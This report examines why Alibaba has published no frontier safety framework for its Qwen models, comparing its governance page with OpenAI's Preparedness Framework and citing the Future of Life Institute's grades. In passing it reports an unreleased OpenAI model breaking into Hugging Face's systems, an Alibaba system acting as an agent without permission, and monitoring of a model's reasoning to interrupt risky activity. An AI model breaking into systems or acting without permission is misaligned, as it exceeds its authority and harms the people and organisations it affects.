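# Why Alibaba has published no frontier safety framework for Qwen

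## What is a frontier safety framework, and who has published one?

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family of AI models, which write text and code and carry out tasks. It has released many of them with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, graded nine AI developers in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud, the division responsible for Qwen, as one of four developers without a published frontier safety framework.

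A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document setting out which severe risks it tests for, at what point it will act, and what it will then do. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of them centre on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model reaches this threshold, we will apply these safeguards or not release it". The company makes the promise before it has the model, so outsiders can later compare it with what the company did.

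### The parts of a framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is a useful example because it is detailed and OpenAI has since had to apply its strictest provisions.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. An ability qualifies only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. There must also be a way to measure progress toward that harm. The harm must be one that people could not already cause with older tools, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

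Other companies name much the same dangers. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared the published documents. Some companies add autonomous replication (a model copying itself to other servers and paying for its own upkeep), large-scale persuasion, or a model that deceives its own developer.

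For each risk, the company then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger a defined response. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice (someone with only basic technical training) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person to do a harmful task, compared with other available tools. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or new agent without human help once connected to laboratory equipment.

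Companies word their thresholds differently. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction covered significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind's covered help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds to expected harm at severe scale. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely much more on benchmark scores. When a threshold is a verbal description, somebody has to judge whether test results meet it.

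The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, not whether it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software. If the company plans to release the weights, testers may first train the model further, as an attacker could. For biological weapons, specialists have written tests covering five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring and growing the agent to releasing it.

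OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers before deploying it. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The framework also requires tests for some agents that only OpenAI's own staff use, and it can require new tests when the company changes how it offers an existing model, for instance by releasing the weights.

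Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or loss of control, and the framework ties them to the thresholds. If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must have security controls to protect it and, before external release, protections against misuse. These protections can include training the model to refuse, monitoring users, and restricting access. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misbehaviour by the model before using it on a large scale internally. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards for that level, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

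OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, reads the test results and a report on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. This means the people who want to ship a product can also overrule a finding that it is unsafe. The Future of Life Institute has advised OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the group.

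OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

### One threshold from test to consequence

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became relevant in August 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on them, known as zero-day exploits, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

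A model would meet the threshold if, in testing, it produced working exploits without human guidance for many well-defended systems of the kind that companies and governments use. Breaking into one weakly protected server would not be enough. A model that could automate a complete attack on "reasonably hardened" targets would be rated High, and the company could release it once adequate safeguards were in place.

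On 7 August OpenAI announced that its tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, had come close enough to matter. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI acted on the doubt without waiting for a firm finding:

- It moved higher-capability models into isolated test environments, with restricted access to networks and tools and stronger protection for the weights.
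- It set monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training, and to interrupt high-risk activity.
- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.
- It undertook to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

Later that month OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause also followed a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

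OpenAI's framework led it to publish a finding and adopt a set of burdensome measures within days. But OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, and outsiders could not check whether the August measures were enough, because the 2025 text set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders can make this criticism only because OpenAI had published a rule to hold it to, whereas Alibaba has published none for Qwen.

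### Documents that are easily confused with a framework

AI companies publish a good deal of other material about safety, and much of it is useful without being a framework.

A list of ethical principles commits a company to values such as fairness or human control, but it includes no test and sets no threshold at which the company must act.

A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a product, whereas a capability threshold applies because of what the model can do, even if every customer behaves well. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it judged that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now addresses persuasion partly by forbidding customers to use its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, regardless of the model's capabilities.

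A content filter is software that blocks harmful requests or answers. It can be one of the safeguards in a framework, but a good filter is no evidence that the model itself lacks dangerous abilities. This matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filter.

A model card, or system card, reports on a single model, usually at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of refusing), answers to health questions, factual errors and signs of misaligned behaviour, and then the tests under the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out in advance what the company must do about the results recorded in the card. A developer can therefore publish dangerous-capability results in a model card without having committed to act on them.

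### From the first policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December.

Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess its models' risks and when it might not deploy them. According to the UK government, signatories also promised accountable governance and public transparency about their approach, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot sufficiently mitigate its risks.

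Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen. In February 2025, Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the list (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. It then checked each policy for nine elements.

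| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out the model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
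| Stated timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Only six of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements. Cohere's document is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and has no capability thresholds. So on a strict reading of the definition above, closer to nine than twelve companies had a framework. The elements that all twelve share, such as oversight and periodic updates, are the least demanding, because a company can promise them without saying what would make it stop.

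### The position in late 2026

The best-known publishers have revised their documents since METR's count. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 in *Published company policies*, an index that METR keeps up to date. OpenAI has added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. It found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker, and that several companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause.

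The four companies in the index without a framework were Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had marked Z.ai's framework as published. That entry was probably a mistake, because METR listed Z.ai among the companies that had published nothing, and the institute's later index agrees with METR. Every company with a framework in the index was already among METR's twelve publishers, and the index did not grade the other seven.

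Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments. The institute's November 2025 table lists both Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for all twenty signatories without including Alibaba. Besides the twelve publishers, it names six signatories that had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. The other two are IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Alibaba has therefore broken no Seoul promise, whereas Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised a framework and not delivered one by the end of 2025.

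Alibaba is also missing from the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. The official lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, lists nine governments and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Neither list includes the Chinese government or any Chinese company, but Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are also missing from both, so nationality alone does not explain the absences. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements.

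The Paris text commits developers to less than a framework would. Signatories agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. They also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, which is directly relevant to open-weight models. The text does not require each company to publish thresholds or to say what it will do when a model crosses one. The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Mistral signed at both Seoul and Paris but still had no published framework in June 2026, two years after Seoul.

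## What has Alibaba published about Qwen's safety, and what is missing?

Alibaba has published ethical principles, a usage policy, a little safety research and some claims about individual models. It had not published a frontier safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index. The index would not reflect anything Alibaba issued later, so the absence is less well established after that date. The closest thing to a framework is a page on Alibaba's corporate website about how it governs its models. On 3 September 2026, the rules on that page included no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting a release.

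### Alibaba's model governance page

Alibaba's *Model Governance* begins with six principles for developing AI: people-centricity, inclusion and integrity, privacy protection, safety and reliability, trustworthiness and controllability, and open co-governance. Alibaba commits to applying them throughout a model's life and lists five phases: algorithm design, model training, safety evaluation, content generation, and guidance on use.

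The principles appear to come from Alibaba's Technology Ethics Committee. In *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, the chief technology officer credits the committee with six core principles. He also mentions that Alibaba has proposed an "AI governance framework". Answering a question about deepfakes, he described it as a way to fight inappropriate uses of AI. Despite its name, the framework is not a plan for testing models for severe risks.

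Most of the governance page is a usage policy. Alibaba forbids customers to use Qwen to sexually exploit children, invade people's privacy, promote violence or terrorism, commit fraud, spread disinformation or assist human trafficking. It also forbids them to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, unless the law allows it. A separate list covers high-risk situations. Customers should not use Qwen for diagnosis or treatment without a licensed professional, for example, and a qualified person must review its output before it informs a medical, legal or financial decision.

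Neither list includes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or writing malicious software, although weapons and cyberattacks are the dangers that appear most often in Western frameworks. A customer who asked Qwen for help with a pathogen would presumably break the general rule against causing harm. The closest specific rule bars customers from interfering with critical systems such as power grids, healthcare databases and voting machines.

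Alibaba enforces the policy with automated checks, human review and user reports. It can issue warnings, remove content, limit accounts, suspend access or go to court. Nearly all of these measures depend on Alibaba hosting the model, so they offer little protection once someone has downloaded an open-weight Qwen model. Alibaba could still go to court, but it would first have to learn of the misuse.

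Alibaba also describes responsibility as "always resting with the people and organizations who deploy it". Under a frontier safety framework, the developer takes on its own obligations, which apply before any customer has the model.

The table compares the page, as it stood on 3 September 2026, with the usual parts of a framework.

| Part of a framework | Status | What Alibaba has published |
|---|---|---|
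| Named severe risks | Partial | Rules on terrorism and critical infrastructure, but none on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons |
| Capability thresholds | None found | Rules apply to what customers do, whatever the model can do |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Partial | "Safety evaluation" is one of five phases, but the rules name no test for severe harm |
| Safeguards on deployment | Present | Moderation, human review and account limits, not tied to any level of capability |
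| Security for the weights | None found | No stated standard |
| Conditions for halting development or release | None found | Alibaba may suspend a customer, but does not say when it would hold back a model |
| Oversight and accountability | Partial | An ethics committee exists, with no stated power over Qwen releases |
| Procedure for updates | Partial | Alibaba updates its safeguards "regularly", with no schedule or record of changes |

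The page is closer to the weakest documents that METR counted as frontier safety policies than to OpenAI's framework. Cohere's policy, for example, also lacks thresholds and halting conditions. But Cohere addresses the security of its weights, and it published its policy to meet a public pledge to produce a framework. Alibaba made no such pledge at Seoul, and it presents its page as a description of responsible AI in general. The page could become a framework with few other changes if Alibaba added thresholds, named tests and a rule for acting on the results.

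### How the index graded Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, one of the six areas in its index. The company's overall grade was also D-, unchanged from the previous edition. The institute averaged grades set by outside experts.

On the institute's scale, an F in this area means "No credible framework". DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Alibaba and Z.ai had no framework either, but did slightly better because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Companies without a framework could also gain a little credit for signing broader commitments. Alibaba had signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a voluntary industry pledge, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". xAI had a framework but received only a D, so the gap between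 a poor framework and none was a single step on the scale.

That evidence is thin. The institute's grading sheet for frameworks has thirteen rows, which cover how a company identifies risks, sets limits, reduces risks and governs the whole process. Alibaba's entry is "not applicable" in six rows, including those on turning risk limits into measurable thresholds, on audit and on oversight. The other seven contain only passages from the industry pledge, which are the same for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, so no row describes anything Alibaba does by itself.

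Elsewhere in the index, the Future of Life Institute lists a "two-layered safety strategy" among Alibaba's strengths. The layers are the team that works on the Qwen models and the security team of the wider Alibaba group. This arrangement could be valuable because a group-level team has less stake in any one model's launch date. However, the institute cites no document next to the claim, and the grading sheet's row on safety teams describes Z.ai's team but not Alibaba's. Outsiders do not know how many people work in either layer, what they test for, or whether the security team can delay a release that the Qwen team wants.

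The institute advised Alibaba to publish a full framework, explain its governance structure, and set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. It gave DeepSeek and Z.ai identically worded advice. It also wrote that Alibaba's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

Alibaba did better in some other areas. Its highest grade was a C-, for current harms, where reviewers found its results on safety benchmarks stronger than they had expected. They credited it with "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", meaning it had published information about its models' tendency to act against their users' or developer's intentions. They also judged that the company had "properly addressed" an incident in which an Alibaba system acted as an agent without permission.

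The Future of Life Institute also counted technical papers relevant to extreme risks, up to the end of May 2026, and credited Alibaba with four, all from 2024 or later. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 and Meta nine, while xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none. Alibaba's output is small for a company of its size, but it is the only Chinese developer in the index with any. Its staff evidently do some work on these problems and are free to publish at least part of it, so a general policy of silence on safety is a poor explanation for the missing framework.

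### Published tests of dangerous capabilities

A company can test for dangerous capabilities without having a framework, so the Future of Life Institute examined published tests separately. It looked at each developer's flagship model, which for Alibaba was Qwen 3.5 Max, and covered five areas:

- biological and chemical weapons
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- scheming and misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer
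- manipulation of people

The entry for Qwen 3.5 Max is "Not Mentioned" in all five areas. The institute also found no account of how testers had tried to draw out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it extra tools or removing its tendency to refuse. Alibaba received an F for risk assessment, as did Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Alibaba shares one of the gaps with the other developers in the index. The institute looked for human uplift trials, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and found none for any of the nine flagship models. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, but not on the one in the index.

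Meta's entry illustrates what Alibaba's lacks. Meta reported that its flagship, Muse Spark, reached the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats before the company applied safeguards. It then judged that the safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level at which its framework permits release. Critics can dispute either judgement because Meta published the threshold, the finding and the resulting decision.

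xAI is an intermediate case. It published scores on tests of biological and cyber knowledge for Grok 4.1, but assigned the model no risk level. Reviewers complained that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about release.

"Not Mentioned" describes what Alibaba has disclosed. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba may privately test Qwen for all five dangers or for none of them.

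### The safety claims for Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Customers therefore use the model through Alibaba's own service, where the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw access. The enforcement measures on Alibaba's governance page are much more useful for Qwen4-Max than for a model that anyone can download.

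Alibaba also removed some training data to limit Qwen4-Max's usefulness for cyberattacks while preserving its defensive functions, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE. Maldonado (2026), in *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-Max con 2,4 billones de parámetros*, also describes filtering meant to remove offensive capabilities. Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) mentions announced safeguards against dangerous uses more generally.

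A model trained to refuse may still have the dangerous knowledge, and a clever prompt or further training can bring it out. Filtering the dangerous material out of the training data leaves less to bring out. This makes filtering especially attractive for open-weight models, whose users can remove other protections, although a determined user can also train the missing material back in.

Filtering attack knowledge out of training data is difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge. An engineer who wants to repair a software flaw has to understand how somebody could exploit it. Light filtering may leave the offensive skill in place, while heavy filtering damages the model's value for defence. A model that is good at general programming may also work out some attacks it never read about. To show that the filtering worked, Alibaba would need to publish results on offensive and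 defensive tasks, preferably next to those of a similar model trained without the filter.

Two further claims attributed to Alibaba remain unconfirmed: that it gave Qwen4-Max additional training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that its internal tests found no significant uplift. If Alibaba did find this, the result would be welcome and would suggest that the company tests for at least one of the dangers that frameworks cover. It would still not be an if-then commitment.

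A company could truthfully report "no significant uplift" after a study too small to detect a serious problem. Suppose that 20 novices plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine and four succeed, while seven out of another 20 succeed with the model. The success rate is 20% in the first group and 35% in the second, but by a standard test the difference would not be statistically significant, because groups this small often differ by that much through chance. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, it would be significant.

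A developer would find less uplift from the same model if it used today's best open-weight models as its baseline instead of OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, because the open-weight models already give some help. The result also depends on whether the testers were novices or trained biologists, which tasks they attempted, and whether the model they used still refused harmful requests.

Even a well-designed, fully published study would describe only one model at one time. An if-then commitment also requires a threshold set before the results come in and a stated response if it is crossed. For example, Alibaba could promise that if novices' completion rate on a set of weapons-related tasks is higher with a Qwen model than with a search engine by more than a specified amount, it will keep the weights closed until outside experts have tested its safeguards. Readers could then check the result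 against the promise. Without a threshold, Alibaba can decide what counts as significant after seeing the results, and outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the launch.

Alibaba also chose to use the filtering for Qwen4-Max, but it has published no rule requiring the same for its next model. Such a rule would matter most for the next open-weight release, because Alibaba cannot recall the weights afterwards.

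### What Alibaba has said about the absence

As far as is known, Alibaba has not explained why it has no framework, and its governance page contains no explanation. On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed nine developers a survey that included questions about their safety practices, frameworks and teams. Five replied, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

Z.ai did reply, and disclosed an unpublished strategy for extreme risks and a formal process for managing the risks of models used inside the company, neither of which the institute had found in public sources. A reply from Alibaba might have settled whether it has an internal framework that it chooses not to publish. Its silence is weak evidence about motive, because companies ignore surveys for many reasons, and Mistral and xAI operate under quite different governments.

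Alibaba came closest to explaining its approach in a speech in late 2024. Liu (2024) reports in *Alibaba has provided a governance path for AI* that Qian Lei, a vice president of the group, told a seminar that Alibaba had put security measures in place for its large models at every stage from research to application. Qian presented this as the way to make models more controllable and less risky to use. Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute also released a report on governing large models, the third year in a row that Alibaba had published research of this kind (Liu, 2024). In a June 2025 filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange, Alibaba told investors that it upholds "rigorous standards in technological ethics and safety".

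These statements suggest that Alibaba sees safety as a set of controls to apply at every stage of development, and that it may consider those controls sufficient. This is an inference, since none of the statements is about frontier safety frameworks. Such controls are also compatible with a framework. OpenAI applies them during training, testing and deployment, and its framework specifies which results require stronger controls.

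## Is Qwen capable enough to need one?

Independent tests in 2026 place Qwen behind the best American models. A plausible reason for Alibaba to have no framework is that whatever Qwen can do is already available elsewhere, so it needs no capability thresholds. Alibaba is not known to have made this argument, and it is weak for a company that releases open weights. It also does not address a model misbehaving on its developer's own servers, a problem that an Alibaba-affiliated team reported in 2025.

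### The case for leaving thresholds to the leaders

Thresholds for misuse usually depend on how much more a model helps than other available tools do. If a stronger model is already on sale, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use that one. The weaker model then adds no danger, and its developer would be paying for tests to learn what the stronger model's developer already knows.

OpenAI's framework partly accepts this reasoning, since it can allow looser requirements when a competitor releases a model less carefully. But it measures uplift against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so dangerous help still counts as dangerous even if rival models offer the same help.

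When the baseline moves, every release makes the next one look safer. Suppose three developers release models in turn, and each model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by five percentage points over the one before. Each developer can truthfully report a small uplift, although the chance has risen by fifteen points in total. Chinese developers release models much like this. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 all appeared within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

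The argument therefore holds only if Qwen is behind and the stronger models will do the same harmful work for the same people.

### How far behind Qwen is

Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, gave it 58 on its Intelligence Index, which then combined nine tests of economically useful work. The model ranked fifth overall and scored 11 points more than Qwen3.7-Max. On GDPval-AA, which compares how well models carry out professional tasks as agents, only two models did better, both from Anthropic.

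The new model was also more likely to make things up. Its hallucination rate on the company's test of factual knowledge was 40%, up from 23% for Qwen3.7-Max, The Decoder reported. A novice who cannot spot a wrong instruction gets less uplift from such a model than one would expect from its overall score.

Alibaba's own figures put Qwen3.8-Max about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen's model card gives scores for both models on 28 tests, of which Qwen3.8-Max led on 13, GPT-5.6 Sol led on 14, and they tied on one. Alibaba built at least four of the tests that its model won. Qwen3.8-Max also had the highest score of the models listed for PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research, although Alibaba used a lighter version that grades only the code. PaperBench is relevant to AI self-improvement, one of the three abilities that OpenAI tracks.

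OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, but Qwen3.8-Max would not necessarily reach that level. It scored more than 16 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and ordinary coding tests do not measure skill at attacking defended systems. Still, the two models were close enough on general work that Alibaba could not have ruled out a High rating without testing for it.

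In November, Alibaba said Qwen4-Max had outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba's published charts were more mixed, as Stan noted. Qwen4-Max narrowly beat Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but was far behind both Opus 5.5 and Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has models work through a computer's command line. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-Max a score of 43, three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

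| Model | Test | Who published the score | Qwen | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Intelligence Index, old version | Artificial Analysis | 58 | Kimi K3 60, Claude Opus 4.8 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | GDPval-AA v2 | Artificial Analysis | 1,739 | Claude Opus 5 1,846, Claude Fable 5 1,743 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | DeepSWE 1.1 | Alibaba | 56.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0, Claude Fable 5 70.0 |
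| Qwen3.8-Max (August) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Alibaba | 86.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8, Claude Fable 5 84.6 |
| Qwen4-Max (November) | Intelligence Index, new version | Artificial Analysis | 43 | Claude Opus 5.5 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 |
| Qwen4-Max (November) | DeepSWE 1.1 | Alibaba | 75.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 74.2 |
| Qwen4-Max (November) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Alibaba | 48.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2, Claude Opus 5.5 59.6 |

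The scores of 58 and 43 are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index in October. Tests with private questions or withheld answers now make up 60% of the score. A September version of Qwen3.8-Max scores 34 on the new index, against a median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*. Qwen4-Max is therefore a clear improvement, but it was 15 points behind October's leader.

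The change of index also widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, from three points to 12. One possible reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better at unfamiliar work than they are. The new index also contains some harder tests, so the wider gap does not prove that this happened.

Users see a smaller difference. On Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, Qwen3.8-Max was 26th in late November with 1,484 points, while the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 (凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026)). On the usual scale for such ratings, a 43-point gap means voters would prefer the leader in about 56% of direct comparisons. Qwen4-Max entered Arena's separate ranking of agents in 18th place.

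So Alibaba's flagships were slightly behind in August and further behind on the tests introduced in October. But Alibaba led in one important class, models that can run on a consumer's own machine. The Batch judged the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released with open weights in August, to be easily the most capable of these. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this model, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), scored 52 on the old index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point less than a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

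### Why a weaker model can still add danger

Leading developers restrict their strongest models, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. In June, while the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 given safety and national security concerns, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was released and matched the agentic abilities of Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Even after release, a leading model may refuse a harmful request, and its developer can monitor customers and close their accounts.

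An attacker therefore cares more about how much the leading model will help him than about how capable it is. Suppose that 20% of novices complete a harmful task with a search engine, 50% with the leading model when its safeguards are off, and 40% with a weaker open-weight model. The weaker model's developer compares 40% with 50% and concludes that its model adds no danger. But if safeguards reduce the leading model's figure to 22%, the weaker model raises the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices who cannot get past them.

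Open weights make this gap hard to close. Users can train the model until it stops refusing, and if someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the downloaded copies will still work.

The main advantage of a downloaded Qwen model for a banned customer is that nobody can ban him again. Price matters less. In August, Qwen3.8-Max cost an average of $1.13 per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with $2.03 for Claude Opus 4.8, but Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2 matched Opus's score for $0.40 per task.

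The best objection to this reply is that Kimi K3 was already available when Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. An attacker who could run one of these huge models could run the other, and Kimi K3 scored higher on the index, so Qwen3.8-Max probably added little to what such an attacker could do. But the index is an average, and a model with a lower average can still be better at one dangerous task. Alibaba would have had to test Qwen3.8-Max to find out whether it was.

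The objection does not work for Qwen3.8-27B, because nothing as capable was available to people with ordinary computers. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, its weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes. The weights of Qwen3.8-Max would take up about 1,200 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory.

Another objection is that restrictions on the leading models achieve little. Axios noted that researchers without Mythos can already find many of the software flaws it finds, and the security company Aisle claimed that its own system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. If so, an open-weight model of similar ability would also add less danger. That may be true for finding flaws, but this evidence doesn't cover biological weapons.

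A developer's decisions also matter more when it is only slightly behind the leader. When a leader holds back a model, defenders gain time to fix the flaws it can find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, estimated in June that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China. If he was right, that time lasts until a Chinese developer catches up six to nine months later and decides whether to release its model's weights.

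### The release of Qwen3.8-Max's weights

Alibaba had released smaller Qwen models with open weights for years, but until August 2026 it had not released the weights of its largest models, the Max line. It first offered Qwen3.8-Max to customers through its own cloud service. The next day, Quartz (2026) reported that Alibaba planned to release the weights a week later, so the company had decided on the release before it could learn much from how the public used the model.

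A framework like OpenAI's would first have required Alibaba, among other things, to test whether the model reached a threshold. The model card reports 31 sets of results, covering coding, office work, law, finance, health and general knowledge. None measures how much the model would help someone build a weapon or whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

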